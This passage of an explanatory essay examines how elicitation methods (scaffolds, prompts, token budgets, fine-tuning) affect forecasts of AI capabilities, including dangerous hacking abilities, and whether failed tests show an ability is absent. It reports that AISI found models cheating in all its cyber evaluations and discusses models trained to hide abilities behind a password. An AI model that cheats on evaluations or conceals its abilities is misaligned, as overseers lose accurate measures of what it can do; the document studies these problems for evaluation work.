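The two simple scaffolds differ, which may explain part of the error. The older one, built by Pimpale and colleagues, had more tools but stopped after 50 messages. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 used about a million tokens per problem, which is within the older scaffold's limit of two million, but it may have sent more than 50 messages.

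Most of the error more likely arose because developers got better at training models to work as agents, so later models needed less help from a scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts left out the gains from longer reasoning and might be too low. Those gains were not yet visible in their data. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 34.2% in their scaffold, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33.1%.

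By 2026, even a simple scaffold could elicit strong performance on this benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, one such scaffold, and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, a more elaborate scaffold could still raise scores substantially. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3% in a command-line scaffold and 50.7% in Codex.

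Keeping a scaffold fixed for years is also hard. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that a February 2026 upgrade to the scaffold, test environments and token limits raised scores significantly. SWE-bench cautions that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable. A forecaster who joined the old and new scores into one curve would mistake some of the software improvement for model improvement.

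### Doubts about the benchmark

The comparison depends on scores that may not measure capability well. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests failed any repair that did not define a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the problem description.

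That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. Epoch AI's estimate is lower: 5–10% of problems. The forecasting method assumed that a perfect score was possible, so flawed problems might explain why the high-elicitation forecast was somewhat too high.

The opposite problem is that models had seen some of the answers. The benchmark's problems come from public software projects, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recall details of some problems or their original fixes. While solving one problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced an option that the tests required but the description did not mention. Such recall may also explain how later models scored 97% on a benchmark with so many faulty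 tests.

If memorised answers added x points to both January 2026 scores, then without them the low-elicitation forecast would have been 22.4 − x points too low and the high-elicitation forecast 6.1 + x points too high. These errors are equal when x is about 8, so if memorisation added more than that, the low-elicitation forecast was the closer of the two. Correcting faulty tests would have the opposite effect, raising both scores and making the high-elicitation forecast look even better. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorisation added, so the result for this benchmark favours the best-case forecast but is not conclusive.

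The other two benchmarks add little evidence. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 was 55% and the high-elicitation forecast was 66%. TakeOverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 55%. But in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of a 35-exercise subset on the first attempt. If that figure is comparable, both forecasts were far too low, though the high-elicitation one was closer. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Pimpale and colleagues made only a low-elicitation forecast because no better public results existed.

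### Using fine-tuning to predict when an ability appears

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores at chance, because a flat curve doesn't show when it will start to rise. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that when they fine-tuned models on a task, scores started to rise at an earlier stage of training than with a few-shot prompt. More fine-tuning data moved this point earlier still. They measured how the point moved with the amount of data, then extrapolated to almost no data, which is close to the few-shot case, to estimate when few-shot scores would start to rise.

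They modelled scores as flat up to a threshold and rising in a straight line after it:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, A is the slope, and E is the threshold, the loss below which the ability starts to appear. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They estimated k, α and C from the fine-tuned models. To get the few-shot threshold, they set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt.

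Snell and colleagues tested the formula on checkpoints saved during the training of three OpenLLaMA models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four benchmarks, the 3B checkpoints all had near-trivial few-shot scores, while the larger models eventually did better. The researchers fitted the formula to the 3B checkpoints only and used the larger models to check its predictions. They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in loss. All four predictions succeeded, with errors between 0.003 and 0.064.

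They then removed the most advanced 3B versions to see how early they could have made the prediction. The next table shows how much more training compute went into the first model with the ability than into the most advanced model used in a successful prediction. The last column converts this into time, assuming that training compute doubles every six months.

| Benchmark | Compute ratio | Approximate warning |
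|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 13 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 6 months |

These results are best cases. On CommonsenseQA, removing the last 3B version raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985, which makes the prediction useless. The random choice of fine-tuning examples also mattered. Snell and colleagues drew two samples of each size, and on CommonsenseQA the first set alone gave an error of 1.557 and the second 0.035. A forecaster who doesn't yet know the answer would have no simple way to tell which set to trust.

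They also chose tasks on which they already knew the larger models had succeeded, so the results don't show how often the method would predict an ability that then fails to appear. They made one real forecast, for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which all the Llama 2 models scored close to zero. They estimated the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has only 70 billion parameters.

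Even so, this is the best evidence that stronger elicitation can improve a forecast. The target is an ordinary few-shot score, but nearly all the useful information for predicting it came from the fine-tuned models. When Snell and colleagues left the small models' few-shot scores out of the fit, the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed.

On MMLU, using five solved examples instead of none did not meaningfully move the threshold. *Prefix tuning*, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a short sequence of numbers that acts like an optimised prompt, helped models already past the threshold but did not meaningfully move it either. Fine-tuning did move it, and even a version that tightly constrains how the model's parameters can change moved it about as much as full fine-tuning.

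Snell and colleagues conclude that changing the parameters may be necessary, though they add that hundreds or thousands of solved examples in the prompt might also work. They did not vary the answer format in these prompt experiments. On MMLU, the model that Gu and colleagues followed through training showed signs of learning with answer text while it was still at chance with answer letters, so a better format might have given an early warning without fine-tuning. If so, the prompts that Snell and colleagues tried failed because they didn't help with the skill the models lacked.

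### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies compares forecasts from best-prompt curves with forecasts from fixed-prompt curves. Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and looked for the best post-training. Pimpale and colleagues compared scaffolds, but the best public results came from many teams with different budgets. Snell and colleagues relied on fine-tuning, and Lourie and colleagues looked only at the regularity of existing curves.

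The PaLM results on two inverse scaling tasks, Redefine Math and Negation QA, allow a very small comparison. Simple forecasts from the original prompts missed the later scores with those prompts by 10 and 29 points, while forecasts from the best of three formats missed the later best scores by 6 and 2 points. But these tasks were selected for their falling curves, so they are a poor sample of tasks in general.

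A proper test would run the same set of prompts on models from several years, give each model an equal search budget, and measure the best scores on held-out questions. It would then fit one curve to the older models' fixed-prompt scores and another to their best scores, and check both on the newer models. The tasks should include some with rising, flat and falling curves, and should be chosen before anyone sees the later results. Many older models are still available to download, so researchers could run this test now.

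## Does the gap between ordinary and best prompting grow or shrink as models improve?

The answer depends on the kind of elicitation. Prompt wording seems to matter less for recent models than for older ones, at least on reasoning problems. Large token budgets help newer models more than older ones on long tasks in cybersecurity and hard mathematics. Results for scaffolds conflict.

### How a changing gap distorts a forecast

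The score with the best prompting, F, equals the score with ordinary prompting, A, plus the elicitation gap, G. Extending the trend in A therefore gives the right slope for F only if G stays constant. The invented scores below are for three successive models, and the last two columns extend each straight-line trend to a fourth model.

| Gap | A | G | F | Forecast A | Forecast F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
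| Constant | 20, 30, 40 | 25, 25, 25 | 45, 55, 65 | 50 | 75 |
| Growing | 20, 30, 40 | 5, 15, 25 | 25, 45, 65 | 50 | 85 |
| Shrinking | 20, 30, 40 | 45, 40, 35 | 65, 70, 75 | 50 | 80 |
| Growing, with A falling | 50, 45, 40 | 0, 15, 30 | 50, 60, 70 | 35 | 80 |

If the gap stays constant, the fixed-prompt forecast predicts the right rate of improvement but is too low by the size of the gap. The forecaster can easily correct this by testing one model with the best methods to measure the gap, then adding it to the forecast. With a gap of 25 points, a forecast of 50 becomes the correct 75.

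The repair fails if the gap is changing. With the growing gap, adding the latest value also gives 75, which is 10 points too low, and the error grows by another 10 points with every later model. With the shrinking gap, it gives 85, which is 5 points too high. In the last row, the gap grows faster than the fixed-prompt score falls, so the best achievable score rises while the fixed-prompt score falls. This happened on Redefine Math, where the gap between the original prompt and the best of three formats was 0, 6, 25 and 46 points for the four PaLM models.

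The gap in percentage points also has to shrink as scores approach 100%, which can make prompting look less important than it is. In a July review of capability metrics, METR (2026) mentions another scale, the number of "nines" of reliability, which is −log₁₀(1 − p) for a success rate p. If a better prompt takes one model from 90% to 99% and another from 99% to 99.9%, each gains one nine, although the gains in points are 9 and 0.9.

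### Wording

In 2022, the gap due to prompt wording was wider for larger models, because written reasoning helped mainly them. Models now reason without being asked, so some of the gain that used to count toward G counts toward A. The results of Aali and colleagues fit this explanation. Better prompting added 12.6 points to Qwen3 4B but only 2.3 to o3-mini, which reasons before answering whatever the prompt. o3-mini also had the highest baseline score, but it still had plenty of room to improve.

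Elaborate instructions may even have begun to hurt performance. Khan's strict rules helped GPT-4o and, by 2 points, the weaker GPT-4o-mini, but hurt GPT-5. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. Bags cost $2 each, so she spends $24. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o reduced the 16 guests to 12 and then applied the 0.75 again, which gave nine bags and $18. The strict prompt prevented this mistake. Khan thinks the same rules made GPT-5 read problems too literally.

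The loss on GPT-5 is about 31 answers out of 1,317, nearly three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it doesn't lower the best achievable score, because a tester would keep the plain prompt. The gap between the plain prompt and the best one goes from 2 points to 4 and then to zero. All of these scores are above 90%, which leaves little room for a gap. Khan also lists the GPT-5 version as an October 2024 preview, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model was tested.

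In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied sensitivity to wording in 50 models with downloadable parameters. They split a model's output score into *interactions*, the contributions of particular combinations of words. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together push the model towards "beginner". They then changed the prompt template without altering its meaning, such as by writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and measured how much the important interactions changed. On their scale, an interaction that goes from 0.624 to 0.608 has changed by about 0.03, and one that goes from 0.518 to −0.059 has changed by 2, the maximum.

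By this measure, larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. Instruction tuning and solved examples also reduced sensitivity. But the measure differs from an elicitation gap. Most of a model's important interactions were unstable even when it gave the same answer with both templates, so they can change a lot without affecting accuracy. The experiment also tested only trivial changes, and a model unaffected by capitalization may still benefit from an instruction to check its work.

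Studies of accuracy give less consistent results. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested models that answer questions about images. They put each question into 48 formats that differed only in the option labels, the punctuation around the labels and the separators between options. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on V*Bench, a set of questions about high-resolution images. The ordinary score is the average over all formats.

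| Model | Average format, % correct | Best format, % correct | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 77.44 | 81.71 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 80.52 | 81.54 | 1.02 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 34.41 | 36.25 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 45.09 | 47.65 | 2.56 |
| GPT-5.2 nano | 59.70 | 61.41 | 1.71 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 70.05 | 71.81 | 1.76 |

The gap shrinks with model size in the Qwen family, grows in the Gemma family and hardly changes in the GPT family. Qwen's average score rises by 3 points while its best score stays level, so a forecaster who used an average format would see progress that the best format doesn't show. Most of these gaps are small, and part of each comes from picking the best of 48 scores. For the smaller Qwen model, the paper's text reports a variation of 7.1 points, but the lowest and highest scores in its table are 9.1 points apart.

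Rosenthal and colleagues found the largest effect on another dataset, where changing the format changed LLaVA-OV's score by nearly 50 points. They trace part of the instability to how some models split text into tokens. If "(A" becomes a single token, the model never receives "A" by itself, although it has to answer with "A". Gemma-3 always keeps the label separate, and its accuracy varied least. Making models larger would not necessarily fix this problem.

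The evidence that wording matters less as models improve is therefore strongest for instructions to reason, which training has made partly unnecessary. Other instructions may still help large models more than small ones, as Hakim's request for brief answers did on a selected set of problems.

### Scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered a prediction before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models on 139 of its questions, with three attempts at each, in three scaffolds:

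- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
- a design in which a planner, an actor and a rater share the work
- a design in which the model first writes a plan and then carries it out

On the harder of two levels, the best scaffold beat the worst by 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. These figures count crashed attempts as wrong, and a software fault crashed many of the Anthropic models' attempts in the two structured scaffolds. Without the affected attempts, the gap was 22 points for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models. On the easier level, with the same correction, the gap shrank from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, as Starace had predicted. A possible reason is that a strong model can do easy tasks without help, so a scaffold can help only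 on hard ones.

Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money, so the planning step may have done work that the models would normally do themselves. The simple loop also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of its disadvantage. All five models were current at the time, so the experiment compares stronger models with weaker ones rather than newer models with older ones.

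The gap on software repair has shrunk over successive model generations. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best published score was 29 points above its score with a simple scaffold, while the difference for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.5 points. Opus 4.5 had less room for a large gap because its simple-scaffold score was already high.

A February test by METR (2026) also found little benefit from specialised scaffolds. METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, then repeatedly resampled the results. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the resamples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's more elaborate scaffold in only 14.5% of them. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both coding tools are built mainly for interactive use, and GPT-5 sometimes finished a run in Codex by offering more help, although no user was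 there to respond. METR's earlier experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had shown no major improvement either.

At least one benchmark, CORE-Bench, provides a clear counterexample. It tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code than with the benchmark's own scaffold. Correcting some grading errors widened the difference. METR's default scaffolds may have been better than CORE-Bench's, in which case the size of the gap depends as much on the baseline as on the model.

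### Token budgets

The best evidence for a growing gap comes from token budgets. In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns for each hacking task. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, larger budgets raised success rates for older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. An attempt with the full budget cost about $10 on average, which many attackers could afford.

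AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, shows how the token budget affects a forecast. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of hacking task, measured in skilled-human time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For models released over the previous year, the trend in this horizon was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. For the strongest models, the larger budget raised the horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

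Time horizons grow by doubling, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic axis, where a constant gap means a constant ratio. The large-budget trend is steeper, so the ratio between the two horizons is growing. If the small-budget horizon doubles every 4.8 months, a trend 60% steeper doubles every 3 months. After a year, the small-budget horizon is 5.7 times its starting length, and the large-budget horizon is 16 times its starting length. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because AISI had noted in May that its long horizon estimates relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

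McFadyen and colleagues examined why newer models do better at large budgets. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. On all six benchmarks in this analysis, newer models had more tasks within reach, and on five they solved those tasks more reliably. On four, they also needed fewer tokens per solution. Greater efficiency narrows the gap because a model can do more within a small budget, but extending its reach to hard tasks widens the gap because those tasks tend to need more tokens. As the budget grew on FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while later ones generally kept improving.

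The gap doesn't grow on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million added only 0.3 points. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 32 million tokens in Claude Code instead of 8 million, its time horizon barely changed. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and least when feedback is weak. But software repair allows such checks, so this can't be the whole explanation.

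Some of the disagreement about software comes from which token budget counts as ordinary. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and almost none on SWE-Bench Pro, but they started from the largest budgets in common use, 7 million tokens or more.

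Part of the growing gap also comes from the token cap itself. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post from February 2026, distinguishes the extra tokens that longer tasks need from the improvement a model gets by thinking longer about the same task. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A model that can handle 14-hour tasks will therefore run out partway through many of them if it has only 2.5 million tokens. This ruins a forecast that keeps the same cap for years, but it doesn't mean users are missing the model's abilities, since anyone who lets the agent finish will see them.

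### New methods and old models

A new elicitation method usually raises the scores of old models as well. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, introduced a measure for this called *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method. In the notation used here, it is the number k for which

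A(kC, e0) = A(C, e1)

where e0 is the old method and e1 the new one. If a model scores 40% with a new prompt, and a model with ten times the compute scores 40% with the old prompt, the gain is 10. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and put most of the methods they reviewed above 5. If training compute doubles every six months, a gain of 5 is worth about 14 months of growth.

The gap in points between two prompts can grow and then shrink even when the compute-equivalent gain is constant. Suppose that scores with the old prompt are 5, 10, 50, 90 and 95 at five scales, each with ten times the compute of the one before. If the new prompt is always equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, the first four models will score 10, 50, 90 and 95 with it, so the gaps will be 5, 40, 40 and 5 points. A shrinking gap on a nearly solved benchmark is therefore weak evidence that elicitation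 matters less. Compute-equivalent gain can't be measured where the old prompt's scores stay flat or fall as compute increases, because no increase in compute would then match the new prompt.

Published records usually pair each model with the methods of its time, so forecasts based on them combine gains from better models with gains from better methods. Suppose three models released a year apart had best scores of 40, 55 and 70 at release, but score 50, 62 and 70 with the latest methods. The record rises by 15 points a year, but only about 10 of those points come from better models. The 15-point trend may still be right for predicting next year's record if methods keep improving at the same rate, but it is too steep for predicting how next year's model will perform with today's methods.

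Testing old models again would separate the two, but it isn't always possible. When METR moved to a new task suite and new testing software in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major scaffold changes.

### How much ability goes unused?

Researchers disagree about how much undiscovered ability current models have. Those who think it is a lot point out that people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only after its release. AI companies put much more effort into building the next model than into studying the last one, so more ability may go undiscovered with each generation. On this view, the fact that nobody can name a better method today is little evidence that none exists, because few people three years ago could have named the methods in use now.

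The opposing view is that developers now do much of the elicitation before release. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving tasks, so it should bring out most of what the model can do on similar tasks with a similar token budget. Many remaining failures, such as failures to fix difficult bugs in unfamiliar code, also look more like limits of the model than of the prompt. A long, detailed prompt may get around them, but then its writer has done part of the work.

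The two sides may disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Developers earn a lot of money from coding and train models heavily for it. They have probably put less effort into getting models to run a small business or use a graphical desktop, so better training and scaffolds might still help a good deal with those tasks.

One way to estimate the unused ability is to test whether an older model with the best current methods can match a newer one. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the best public scaffold of early 2025 scored 14 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5 in a minimal one. METR also let six models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already heavily optimised. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, but GPT-5.5 and Claude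 Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%.

In both cases, a newer model did something that elicitation had failed to get an older model to do. This suggests that, at least with the methods people have tried, better elicitation improves performance on software tasks by less than a generation or two of model progress does. Developers have worked hardest at elicitation in software, so models may have more unused ability in other fields.

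## Does a flat or falling curve show that a dangerous capability is absent?

A flat or falling curve does not by itself show that a dangerous capability is absent. A flat curve is evidence of absence only to the extent that the test would have found the capability if the model had it. With a single fixed prompt, the chance of finding it may be low, and testers seldom know what that chance is. A falling curve can even be a sign that the model has the capability.

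### From a flat curve to an inability claim

Suppose that a tester asks five successive models to break into a practice network, gives them all the same prompt, and finds that they all score near zero. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The scores are flat under this prompt.
2. So these models can't break into the network.
3. So larger models won't be able to either.

The scores may be flat for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability to break into networks. The model may refuse the request, the scoring program may misread its answers, or all-or-nothing scoring may hide partial progress. The model may also get stuck before it reaches the part of the task that matters. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's test on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI noted that this did not necessarily show that the model was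 bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the part that uses ordinary office computers. A month later, a newer version of the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Because the two versions differ, this doesn't show that the April version could have done it.

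A model lacks an ability, relative to a set of methods E, only if the frontier F(C) is below t, the score that counts as success. So even in a sound test, a failure rules out only the method used, although a single success shows that the model has the ability. On the inverse scaling tasks, for instance, adding one solved example to the prompt was enough to stop most of PaLM's falling curves from falling.

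A success may not be genuine, though, because a model can guess correctly, remember a published solution or exploit a fault in the test. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to check how a model succeeded before counting the result.

Finally, larger models may succeed even if every method fails on the current ones. AISI has a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026). A forecaster who extrapolated from the zero scores of early 2025 would have been badly wrong, even if those scores accurately measured what models could do at the time.

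### How much is a failed test worth?

Failing to find a capability is still some evidence that it is absent, and the evidence is stronger when the search would probably have found it if it were there. Someone who looks around a room and sees no piano can be almost certain there isn't one, but there could still be a needle they didn't see.

Suppose that before the test there is a 20% probability that the model has the ability. If the ability is absent, the curve will be flat 95% of the time. (The other 5% covers lucky guesses, cheating and memorised answers.) Let m be the test's miss rate, the chance that the curve is flat even though the ability is present. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability after a flat curve is

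0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8 × 0.95)

If the test misses a present ability half the time, this is 0.10 / 0.86, or about 12%. If it misses 5% of the time, this is 0.01 / 0.77, or about 1%. The next table adds a third miss rate and a higher starting probability.

| Miss rate | Starting from 20% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 44% |
| 20% | 5% | 24% |
| 5% | 1% | 7% |

The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the test. If a model is already good at programming and finding ordinary bugs, it would be reasonable to start with a probability well above 20% that it can find security flaws. A flat or falling curve from a weak test would then leave a lot of doubt about whether the ability is absent.

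Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence that an ability is absent, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has an ability, and runs four tests that would each miss it half the time. If the tests' errors are independent, four flat curves reduce that probability to about 2%. If the model can't write out its reasoning in any of the four tests, and that is what holds it back, the last three add almost nothing and the probability stays near 12%.

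The hard part is estimating the miss rate. One way is to train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then see whether a team that doesn't know the password can find the ability. This takes many trials. A team with a miss rate of 14% would still find all of 20 hidden abilities about 5% of the time, so 20 successes in a row show only that the miss rate is probably below 14%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 5% takes 59 in a row. An ability that researchers have hidden on purpose may also be easier to recover than one that has never appeared.

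A falling curve on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge is not especially reassuring because, as with the negated questions, a score well below chance can be a sign of knowledge. To use invented numbers, suppose that a falling curve has a 10% chance of appearing if the ability is present but hidden, and a 2% chance if it is absent. Seeing one would then raise the probability of a hidden ability from 20% to about 56%. This argument doesn't apply to tasks such as breaking into a network, where an incapable model scores zero and can't go lower.

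### Can anyone refute "better elicitation might find it"?

The objection that better elicitation might have succeeded applies equally to every failed test, so it gives no reason to doubt one inability claim more than another. No number of failures can refute it, because there is always another prompt to try. It could also be used to defend the claim that GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could design a nuclear reactor if someone found the right prompt.

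The objection becomes testable when it specifies the methods and the budget. For example, a developer might claim that nobody with $10,000, a month and published tools could get a certain model to take over the practice network. A team with those resources can try, and one success would disprove the claim. If the team fails, the critic has to argue that real attackers would have more money or skill, or would use a method the team overlooked. People can check such arguments.

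Nobody can test methods that don't exist yet, so claims about them can only be probabilistic. The history of elicitation on similar tasks gives some guidance. If each extra month of work has added less than the one before, and new scaffolds rarely improve much on well-tested old ones, the remaining gap is probably small. If new methods still regularly double the scores of old models, the gap could be large. So far, better scaffolds have produced small gains on METR's software tasks and a large one on CORE-Bench.

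How much doubt is acceptable depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. Suppose a precaution would fully prevent a harm that will occur if the model has the ability. The precaution is worthwhile if the harm is more than 1/P times its cost, where P is the probability that the ability is present. The weak test leaves a 12% probability, so the harm has to be about nine times the cost. After the strong test, it has to be about 77 times the cost. For harms on the scale of a pandemic, the probability that remains after even the strong test would justify expensive precautions.

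The opposite mistake is to credit the model with something the prompt or fine-tuning supplied. If the prompt contains a finished attack and the model copies it out, the result shows only that the model can copy. In less obvious cases, an expert breaks a hard problem into easy steps and the model does each one. An attacker who could write such a prompt would gain little from the model.

Two simple checks can help show whether a success came from the model or from the prompt. The tester can give the same prompt to a much weaker model, and if that model also succeeds, the prompt probably supplied most of the solution. The tester can also write the instructions before seeing the test problems and use the same text for all of them. Advice to check an answer before submitting it would help on almost any task, but telling the model where the flaw is in a particular program gives it part of the answer.

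### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

A dispute from 2024 shows how far a test format can hold scores down. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) is a set of security tests that Meta published that April. Some of them measured whether a model could exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines. A generator wrote most of the programs at random so that models could not have memorised the solutions. A model scored 1.0 for passing a test and could get partial credit on some tests.

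The scores were low, and most models got zero on the buffer overflow tests, which involve making a program write past the end of a block of memory. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt the attack or defence of computer systems. But they expected further improvement, because models that were better at programming had scored higher.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, objected to the format. Each model received the full text of a program and had to reply immediately with a single input that would trigger the flaw, without writing out any reasoning. A human expert would run the program, see what happened and try again.

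Glazunov and Brand had been building a scaffold called Naptime that lets a model work in this way. The model can look through the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger, and Naptime automatically checks whether an attempt has succeeded. Each attempt can take up to 16 steps. They tested four models on Meta's problems, first with the original prompt and then with Naptime. The table gives the buffer overflow scores for a single attempt and for the best of 20.

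| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

With the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo was barely better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was barely better than the smaller Flash. A forecaster with only those scores would have drawn a flat line. With Naptime, the stronger model in each pair was far ahead.

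Scores with the original prompt also ranked the models in the wrong order. Over 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with the original prompt and 0.21 with Naptime, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0.02 to 0.99. All the successes with the original prompt were partial, and a model could get one by producing an input of about the right length. The GPT models' replies varied more, so they hit the right length more often. Their higher scores with that prompt apparently had little to do with understanding the programs.

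Glazunov and Brand's headline increase, from 0.05 (the best score in Meta's paper) to 1.00, combines the effects of the tools and extra attempts. In their own runs, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.02 to 0.71, while 20 attempts with the original prompt scored only 0.20. So most of the gain on these tests came from the scaffold, including the room it gave the model to reason.

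The results were less impressive on a second set of tests, in which the model had to make a more complicated program crash. The headline score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but some of the programs had an easy way to crash that the designers had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the best score was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the original prompt with the same number of attempts and the same crash-detection software. On a single attempt, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.26 to 0.32 and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.27 to 0.22. On these tests, the scaffold helped mainly when combined with repeated attempts.

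The first Naptime results also understated what the weaker models could do, even with good tools and many attempts. Neither Meta's prompt nor Glazunov and Brand's original prompt said that the buffer overflow tests required exploiting a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The higher score fairly reflects the model's own ability, because the added sentence stated only the goal, which any attacker would know.

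Glazunov and Brand thought that the tools needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful effect on security researchers' daily work, which is close to Meta's conclusion about practical impact. Every test program had a flaw, and the model always knew how to deliver its input, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look. Meta's conclusion may have been correct at the time, but the re-test showed that the low scores were poor evidence for it.

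It did not stay correct for long. By November 2024, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program (Willison, 2024). Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro, though possibly a later version than the one that had scored 0.01 with Meta's prompt.

By 2026, AI models routinely found software flaws. The security firm Forescout tested 50 models, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, all of them completed its basic vulnerability research tasks and half could write working exploits. A year earlier, 55% of the models it tested failed the basic tasks and 93% failed to write exploits. The best models no longer needed complex prompts, so an ordinary user could get results that had required a specialised scaffold in 2024. Forescout sells security products, and it may not have tested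 the same models in both years.

Forecasts of these abilities have also been too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizon on hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. It revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the revised trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Both models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in the suite. When scores are this close to the maximum, the curve will be flat for later models however much they improve.

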